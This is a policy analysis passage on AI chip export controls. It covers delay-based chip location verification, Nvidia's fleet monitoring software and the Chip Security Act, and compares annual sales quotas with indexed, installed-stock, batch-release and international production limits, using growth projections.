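A slow reply is harder to interpret because cable detours, network equipment and the signing itself all add time. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to reply. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data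 centres in the same city.

Satellite positioning is much more precise. But it is easier to falsify, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report that helped develop the proposal.

### What a reply proves

A valid reply proves that a particular chip was switched on, connected and within a certain distance of the server. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed this test, because a replica with a copied serial number has no secret key.

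A chip's reply to a location check does not identify the chip's owner or workload. It also does not show who is using the chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. Location checks therefore do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The check also cannot locate a chip in a crate or warehouse. This is a serious gap because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices cover only shipments that officials already suspect.

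BIS could narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. If a chip delivered to Johor had not replied after three months, BIS would have a reason to send an inspector, though the chip might have been moved long before then.

A determined smuggler can also interfere with the measurement, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining location checks with a chip registry and placing many servers near high-risk countries.

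Avellar and Grunewald still rate delay-based location checks as highly effective, and the checks need no access to the building. CSET's researchers reached a similar conclusion after reviewing physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and delay-based checks qualified. Avellar and Grunewald also rated requests to return a chip highly, but CSET judged mail-in inspections not secure enough.

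CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

### From a prototype to Nvidia's software

A rudimentary version of the check has already worked on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 460 H200s at the $27,000 each that Chinese buyers reportedly pay. BIS would also need staff to investigate chips that failed the check or did not reply.

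In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia presented it as an optional service for improving reliability. A company official said it could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to offer this feature first on its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older models.

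The software collects data on power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. The system signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia builds into each chip and sends them to an Nvidia server, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. Nvidia and BIS can then check the result against the data centre named in the export licence.

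On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Reports differ on whether the requirement depends on where the company is based or where it operates, so it is unclear whether it would cover an American neocloud's data centre in Norway.

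Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not explain how it would enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignored it. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a fifth of what the UAE could reportedly buy in one year.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location features in chips, but did not propose requiring them.

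The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. It then became part of the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In November the administration was discussing the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Scott was the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

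The bill's effect would depend on the Commerce Department, because the bill does not prescribe a technology. It allows facility inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory tools alone were not secure enough, so a company that relied only on them could comply with the law and still provide weak evidence of where its chips are.

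The flexibility allows for data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, say such sites could use periodic audits instead.

### The arguments over compulsory checks

Supporters' main argument is that BIS loses track of chips after export. A location check would show investigators where to look and force smugglers to spend money on evading it. CSET does not expect it to stop all smuggling, and thinks the size of the deterrent effect cannot be known. Supporters also say the extra burden would be small, because data-centre chips already transmit data on temperature and power.

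In October 2026, after an Israeli security firm identified 32 banned B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling a "nonfactor". It said recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have detected. Smuggled chips can also be a small share of Nvidia's sales and still make up a large share of China's computing power, about a third by Epoch AI's central estimate.

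The industry also questioned whether the technology would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

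Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's announcement in November makes it hard to defend the claim that the technology is infeasible. Whether it works at a global scale is still partly open, because Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries and the software now covers only 100,000. Most of those probably belong to customers who chose the software, so its performance there is weak evidence of how well it would work against an owner who tried to falsify a chip's location.

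Foreign buyers have more reason to worry about what else the software could do. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denied that they could and says the software only reads data and has no backdoor or kill switch, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

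Even software that only reads data could be sensitive, because power use and temperature show how heavily a customer is using its chips. A buyer in Malaysia might not want an American company to hold that information, let alone share it with the US government. Security specialists told TRT World that a location check need not compromise customers' confidentiality. A narrower system could send only a signed reply, without the performance data.

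Buyers can also benefit if proof of location helps them get more chips. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the AI Diffusion Rule required national validated end users to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the country, and listed delay-based checks as one way to do so. G42's voluntary trial of a live monitoring system suggests that at least one large buyer thinks it is worth accepting monitoring to get more chips.

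### Other checks in the hardware

The Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A smuggled chip would then be useless unless someone bypassed the licence check. Foreign buyers would probably object more strongly to this than to location checks, because Washington could stop their data centres by refusing to renew a licence.

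Chips could also measure how much computation they perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-related mechanisms, including three designs for such a meter. The cheapest adapts performance counters that the H100 already has, but Nvidia built those for debugging, not to resist tampering. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The third spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts computations from an allowance. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, this meter would use at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

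A government with a reliable meter could limit how much computation buyers perform, not just how many chips they own. But Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

Software that classifies workloads is closer to use. In tests with cooperative operators, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

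### Could a sales quota become a running count?

Location checks could give BIS a regularly updated count of the chips operating in a country, which it now lacks. Each chip has a unique key, so an owner could not count the same chip at two sites. If the registry also recorded each chip's model, BIS could use the count to calculate the country's total computing power in TPP.

This would not be the number that an annual quota limits. The table compares the two for a single country.

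| Chips | Count towards a sales quota | Appear in a location count |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and connected | Yes | Yes |
| In transit or storage | Yes | No |
| Installed without an outside connection | Yes | No |
| Broken or retired | Yes | No |
| Brought in illegally from another country | No | Only if they reply to a check |

A count based on location checks can differ greatly from the number of chips exported. None of the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would reply to a server, although BIS should count them as exports. Retired chips create a smaller difference. If the UAE installed 500,000 chips in a year and retired 50,000, the location count would rise by only 450,000. BIS would still need export records to enforce an annual quota, but could use the location count to check whether exported chips had reached their destination. It could use the location count more directly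 to enforce a limit on installed computing power, such as the ceilings for national validated end users.

A full count would be much better than sampling at finding missing chips. Inspectors who sampled 150 chips would probably not notice if 223 B300s disappeared from a campus of 500,000, whereas a location check would list all 223 as unresponsive. But the same campus would also lose about 2,250 chips a year to faults, at the 0.45% annual replacement rate in the study of American GPUs. BIS would have to see the broken chips, or proof of their destruction, to know which unresponsive chips were missing.

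The count would also have to cover nearly every chip. Nvidia's requirement does not appear to include the large American cloud companies, which were to receive four fifths of the UAE's reported quota. It also does not cover chips from AMD or Cerebras, both of which G42 has worked with. The Chip Security Act could extend checks to all these exporters, but Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes it as applying before export. Chips already abroad might therefore go uncounted unless their owners agreed to install an update.

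BIS would also need regular access to the results. Nvidia has promised to make locations available for government audits, but not to supply them continuously. A reasonably complete national count looks achievable within a few years if the Commerce Department requires signed replies from every connected chip. Nvidia's servers cannot locate a chip precisely enough to distinguish between nearby campuses, so BIS would still have to send someone to check the count at a single campus.

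## Fixed annual quotas compared with other limits

A government that wants to limit a foreign buyer's computing power can cap chip sales each year, cap the total over several years, tie sales to a quantity that grows, or vet the buyer without setting a cap. Since January 2025 the United States has planned or tried all four. The table compares them.

| Limit | Unit | Period | Who holds the allowance | How officials set the number | What BIS learns | What happened |
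|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: country allocation | TPP licensed | Total for 2025 to 2027 | A country | Calculation not published | Its own licence totals | Never enforced |
| AI Diffusion Rule: small orders | TPP received | Calendar year | Each buyer | Fixed at about 1,700 H100s | Sellers' certifications | Never enforced |
| AI Diffusion Rule: national validated end users | TPP installed | Ceiling that rises by quarter | A company, in one country | Forecast of the frontier, less 12 months | Inventories twice a year | Never enforced |
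| Reported UAE quota | "Advanced" chips | Each year from 2025 | G42 (20%), US companies (80%) | Negotiated, basis not published | Not published | Unconfirmed |
| G42 approval | GB300 equivalents | One total | G42 | Not explained | Not published | 35,000 approved in November 2025 |
| UAE approved-entity list | No quantity | To April 2027 for G42 | Named buyers | Not applicable | No regular count required by the rule | In force |
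| H200 sales to China | TPP, by chip model | Total since the model's launch | The exporter | Half of US shipments | US shipments, laboratory tests, remote users | About 880,000 chips approved, few in mainland China |
| November 2026 rule | TPP rented to restricted companies | At any time | A data centre and its linked sites | Fixed at about 750 H100s | Licence applications, suppliers' customer checks | In force |

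Only two of these are fixed annual quotas. BIS never enforced the quota for small orders, and nobody outside the two governments can confirm the UAE quota. The United States has therefore never run a large annual quota in public, and arguments about such quotas rely on arithmetic and experience with other kinds of limits.

### Planning and sharing out chips

The most practical argument for an annual quota is that buyers and suppliers can plan around it. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank report from early 2025, a data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and most of that money is borrowed. Lenders assume that paying customers will arrive quickly. If officials take a few extra months to approve the chips, the operator has loan payments to make and no revenue. An operator who knows it can buy 100,000 chips every year can order electrical transformers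 and sign up customers for that number.

A fixed annual quota works only if the exporting government treats the number as a commitment, which Washington has not visibly done for the UAE. Suppliers also depend on the buyer's government, as Nvidia found when Chinese officials held back H200 chips that BIS had approved.

The unit of the quota determines whether the operator or the exporting government bears the risk of a new chip generation. With a quota in chips, the operator knows how many racks to build, but the government doesn't know how much computing power it has agreed to sell. With a quota in total processing performance (TPP), the government knows how much computing power it has agreed to sell, but the operator doesn't know how many racks to build. CSIS describes Malaysian data centres designed for liquid-cooled racks that draw up to 130 kilowatts. If a fixed TPP allowance covers fewer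 chips of each new generation, the operator can't fill those racks with current chips, and filling them with older ones wastes the expensive cooling.

American quotas do a poor job of sharing out scarce chips, although supporters can also defend quotas on this ground. The American quotas are ceilings and reserve no chips for the buyer, so Nvidia can still sell its whole output to American customers. A country's quota also has to be divided among its buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule's allocations were first come, first served, and CSIS expected governments to step in and put national projects ahead of private firms. The H200 rule protects American supply more directly, because exporters must certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders.

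A large quota does affect what is left for others. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which means the year added about 10 million. If the UAE's reported 500,000 chips were B300s, they would have equalled 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of that increase.

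### How quickly a fixed number ages

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. If that continues, a quota fixed in TPP covers a rapidly shrinking share of what the world buys:

share after *t* years = initial share ÷ 2.5^*t*

After one year the quota has 40% of its initial share, and after two years 16%.

A quota set as a number of chips loses share more slowly because each new generation of chips is more powerful. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance for 16-bit work doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best available chip would improve 1.62-fold a year, and the quota's share would fall each year to 1.62 ÷ 2.5, or 65%, of its previous level.

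| Years after the quota is set | World sales | TPP quota: share of sales | Chip quota: computing power | Chip quota: share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 1.6 | 65% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% | 2.6 | 42% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 4.3 | 27% |

A fixed annual quota for the UAE that began at 17% of world AI chip sales in 2025 would fall to about 7% of world sales in 2027 if counted in chips, and to under 3% if counted in total processing performance (TPP).

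These results depend on growth rates that could change. CSIS assumed that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, and calculated that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. At that slower rate of improvement, a chip quota would keep 33% of its share after two years instead of 42%. Epoch AI found some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. If sales only doubled each year, a TPP quota would keep a quarter of its share after two years.

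A rising schedule can fall behind too. BIS intended its ceilings for national validated end users to lag the frontier by 12 months, which implied a frontier cluster of about 270,000 H100s at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a single site had already reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the record would have been about 540,000 by December, twice what BIS seems to have expected. A company at its ceiling would have been about 18 months behind the largest site at the end of 2026 and more than two years behind at the end of 2027.

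Whether ageing is a fault depends on what the quota is for. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead may welcome a limit that tightens without a new decision. But for a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a fixed amount of computing power becomes a weaker limit over time. Egan cites research that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months. After one year, the same TPP could therefore train a model that would need 2.8 times as much today, and after two years, one that would need eight times as much.

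*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens as the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls. More groups find the capability worth acquiring, so the regime has more groups to monitor even if the policy stays the same. In this model, export controls delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. A fixed TPP quota can therefore become both too small for a commercial partner and too large for security in the same year.

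### From yearly sales to an installed stock

The chips a buyer can use include those it bought in earlier years:

stock at year end = stock at the start + chips delivered − chips retired

The table assumes that the UAE takes its full reported quota every year from 2025, starting with B300s, and that operators retire chips after five years. It shows the resulting stock if the annual quota is fixed at 27 billion TPP, the total for 500,000 B300s, and if it is fixed at 500,000 chips, with each year's chips 1.62 times as powerful as the last.

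| End of year | TPP quota: H100-equivalents installed | Chip quota: chips installed | Chip quota: H100-equivalents installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 0.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 2026 | 3.4 million | 1.0 million | 4.5 million |
| 2027 | 5.1 million | 1.5 million | 9.0 million |
| 2028 | 6.8 million | 2.0 million | 16 million |
| 2029 | 8.5 million | 2.5 million | 28 million |
| 2030 | 8.5 million | 2.5 million | 46 million |

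From 2029 the number of chips stays at 2.5 million, because each delivery only replaces the chips that operators retire. This total is close to the 2.6 million B300s that the planned 5-gigawatt campus could power. Computing power also levels off under a TPP quota, but under a chip quota it keeps growing and reaches 27 times the 2025 figure by 2030. Electricity might limit this growth first, since newer chips tend to draw more power.

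Supporters of annual quotas say these limits make foreign capacity grow at a known pace. In the model, this is true only if the quota is measured in total processing performance (TPP).

A buyer's share of the world's installed computing power falls more slowly than its share of sales, because old chips keep running. If the world added 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and adds 25 million in 2026, the installed stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026, from 15 million to 40 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year. The UAE's share would fall from 11% at the end of 2025 to 5% at the end of 2027 under a TPP quota, or to 9% under a chip quota.

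### How much leverage each release gives

An annual quota could also give the exporting government leverage, because the government can threaten to withhold the next release. Under a TPP quota, this threat would weaken over time. In the model, a UAE that received nothing in 2026 would end the year with half the computing power it expected. In 2030 it would lose only a fifth, because chips from four earlier years would still be running. A chip quota would preserve more leverage, since its newest batch would still provide 42% of the installed computing power in 2030.

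Buyers' alternatives to US chips also matter. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued in early 2025 that most governments wanted AI infrastructure too urgently to wait for a domestic chip industry, and that this gave Washington a strong position until Chinese companies could compete abroad.

Annual quotas are meant to give Washington leverage and let buyers plan ahead, but these aims conflict. If the UAE can count on 500,000 chips next year, Washington loses its best threat, which is to withhold them. But a bank shouldn't lend against a release that Washington can cancel whenever it is dissatisfied. Ordinary licences already provide leverage without a quota. G42, for example, began removing Huawei equipment under American pressure well before anyone reported an annual number.

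### Limiting losses to diversion and rental

A quota also limits how many chips a country can lose to smugglers in a year. The quota reported for the UAE is too large for that limit to be very reassuring. It would allow 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, about 2.6 times Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Smaller quotas could have limited chip purchases in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while the AI Diffusion Rule's allocations for Singapore and Malaysia together came to about 100,000 H100s over three years. If BIS had enforced those allocations from the start of Megaspeed's purchases, the company would probably have had to become a validated end user or buy far fewer chips, whether or not anyone could prove diversion.

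A sales quota limits how much computing power a country has available to rent out to remote users, but the limit can be very loose. The UAE's reported quota for a single year is 27 billion TPP, 2,250 times the amount a data centre can rent to restricted companies before its suppliers need a licence. Critics go further and object that a cap on sales does nothing about remote use, the gap that BIS (2026) meant its November rule to close.

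The rental threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so it doesn't limit the total number of chips in a country. A government that worries about both how many chips a country accumulates and whether Chinese customers rent them needs a national limit as well as a rental threshold.

### Rush orders and hoarding

Buyers who expect a restriction try to stock up before it takes effect. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, six months after Western media reported that it might. Rhodium Group writes that Huawei used the delay to stockpile the memory, which could help it meet its chip production targets for 2025.

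That was a response to an expected ban. A quota that renews every year gives buyers less reason to hoard, because more chips will be available in January. Storing chips is also expensive because they fall behind newer ones. If the best chip improves 1.62-fold a year, a chip stored for a year has about 60% of the performance of its newest competitor. A cumulative cap creates more of a rush, since late buyers may get nothing.

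If unused annual quota expires in December, buyers will order chips they cannot yet install. If it carries over without limit, a country can save several years' quota and then import a frontier-scale cluster at once. As a compromise, regulators could let buyers carry over a limited share, such as a quarter, and require every applicant to have a site with power as well as the purchase order that the AI Diffusion Rule called for.

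A quota counted in chips may also lead buyers to leave their quota unused until a newer model ships. For example, a buyer allowed 100,000 chips in a year gets 50% more TPP from B300s than from B200s.

### Whether refused buyers turn to Chinese suppliers

Chip companies used this objection against the AI Diffusion Rule, and officials later used it to defend the UAE agreement. The evidence for it was weak in 2025. In July, Huawei was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. It had closed no deals, and the Emirati side had shown no interest. Huawei was also offering remote access to a more advanced system in China, which would let it serve foreign customers without exporting scarce chips.

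Huawei's prospects had improved by September 2026. Malaysia was leaning towards its Ascend 910C for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Malaysia would be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and American officials were preparing a rival bid.

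Malaysia's project is weak evidence against quotas, because the country had no quota and companies there could buy American chips without a licence until November 2026. The project's stated aim was greater control over national data, so a larger allowance of Nvidia chips might not have changed the decision. The case may still support the broader objection that governments diversify when they fear American controls. CSIS predicted that some governments would go further and pool resources to design their own modest chips, though it thought the technology was at an early stage.

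The project is also small. Epoch AI estimates that a 910C costs about $20,000 and has roughly three quarters of an H100's performance. Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips, it would get about 25,000, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. That is about 1% of the UAE's reported annual quota.

Huawei has few chips to spare for export. It aimed to make about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, but *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) forecast that this would fall short of demand. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed large orders, and prices had reportedly risen by about 20%. If Huawei exported a tenth of its target, those 75,000 chips would replace 15% of the UAE's annual number of chips and a much smaller share of the computing power.

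A quota that looks safe from Chinese competition in 2026 may need to be larger, or come with better terms, by 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, wants to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years. Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027 and says the 960 series will double the performance of its predecessors, according to RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

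### Alternatives to a fixed number

Indexing is the simplest way to keep a quota from becoming outdated. Suppose a buyer may purchase 100,000 B300s this year, or 5.4 billion TPP. Two years later, a fixed TPP quota still allows 5.4 billion TPP, a fixed quota of 100,000 chips allows about 14 billion, and a quota indexed to world sales allows 34 billion. Indexing keeps the buyer's share of world sales constant, but the exporting government has to accept a sixfold increase in the buyer's annual allowance of computing power over the two years.

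An index also needs good data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. BIS could ask Nvidia for exact figures, but it would also need them from companies such as Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres.

BIS could instead index the ceiling to the largest site known a year earlier. In June 2026, that would have allowed a company 300,000 H100-equivalents. Officials had to forecast the frontier to set limits for validated end users, but they would not have to under this rule, and every company would stay about a year behind the frontier. CSIS proposed a less mechanical version, in which BIS would revise the TPP limits every year to reassure countries in the middle group that the United States was not deliberately leaving them behind.

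Limits set as a share of domestic sales or capacity adjust automatically, but their effect depends on what officials count. The H200 cap hardly grows because it covers a single ageing model, while a combined cap on all models would rise quickly. If electricity shortages slowed American construction, such a limit would tighten just when companies most wanted to build abroad.

Ratios also affect companies unevenly. The AI Diffusion Rule limited each company to placing 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country, and CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed that. A rival with more data centres in the United States could have built the same site and stayed within the limit.

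A limit on installed stock best addresses concerns about frontier training, because a developer can train on all the chips it has, regardless of when it bought them. Owners could replace old chips with new ones but not exceed the total. BIS would need a count of installed chips, which location checks might eventually provide. It would also have to track retired chips, because a five-year-old H100 still works if a smuggler buys it second-hand.

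BIS now vets recipients in the UAE. Vetting avoids the problem of ageing, but it does not limit how many chips a recipient can accumulate unless BIS also sets a ceiling, as it planned to do for validated end users.

The government can also release an annual quota in batches. If a quota of 500,000 B300s were split into ten equal batches, BIS would release each new batch only after inspectors had tried to locate a random sample of the chips already delivered. If the operator diverted a whole batch and the next check detected the diversion, the loss would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents instead of the full quota's 1.7 million. Checking 150 chips would reliably expose a loss that large even after nine deliveries, though smaller diversions could go undetected.

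Delivering the quota in batches also partly meets both the operator's need to plan and the government's need for leverage. The operator knows the annual total and what it must do to receive it, while the government can stop deliveries within weeks. For this to work, BIS would have to publish the test for releasing each batch and set itself a deadline, because an operator with empty racks loses money while it waits for an inspection. BIS published neither a test nor a deadline when it approved G42's 35,000 chips.

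### Quotas in proposed international agreements

American quotas are meant to preserve a national lead, while some researchers would use quotas to slow AI development in all countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would let governments halt any training run above an agreed amount of computation. It would limit chip production as well as trade.

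Under one proposal, the main chip-producing countries would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. National regulators would license the manufacturers, which could be fined or lose their licences for exceeding their quotas. The proposal is modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use, and on OPEC, whose members coordinate how much oil they produce. An international council would also classify buyers and decide how many chips each could receive, while national export agencies would continue to issue export licences.

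A production quota is easier to monitor than an export quota because inspectors would watch a few factories rather than thousands of data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record every batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records. The parties to the agreement would still have to choose between counting chips and counting computing power.

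One proposal would have an expert panel revise the threshold on computing power used for training, because a fixed threshold would become outdated. The panel would lower it when developers matched earlier performance with less computing power, whereas an export quota indexed to keep a trading partner satisfied would rise. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the panel would have to cut the threshold by about 65% a year to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

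A worldwide production quota faces much larger political obstacles than an export quota. The United States can limit Nvidia's sales to Abu Dhabi on its own authority, but a production quota would require the United States to restrain Nvidia and China to restrain Huawei and SMIC, which are both expanding as fast as they can. Al Ramiah and colleagues aim to show what a pause would require, without assuming that governments are willing to impose these limits.

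A production quota limits only new chips, so timing matters too. At the growth rates above, the world's stock will be about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Governments that waited until then to agree on a quota would still have to decide what owners could do with the chips already installed.
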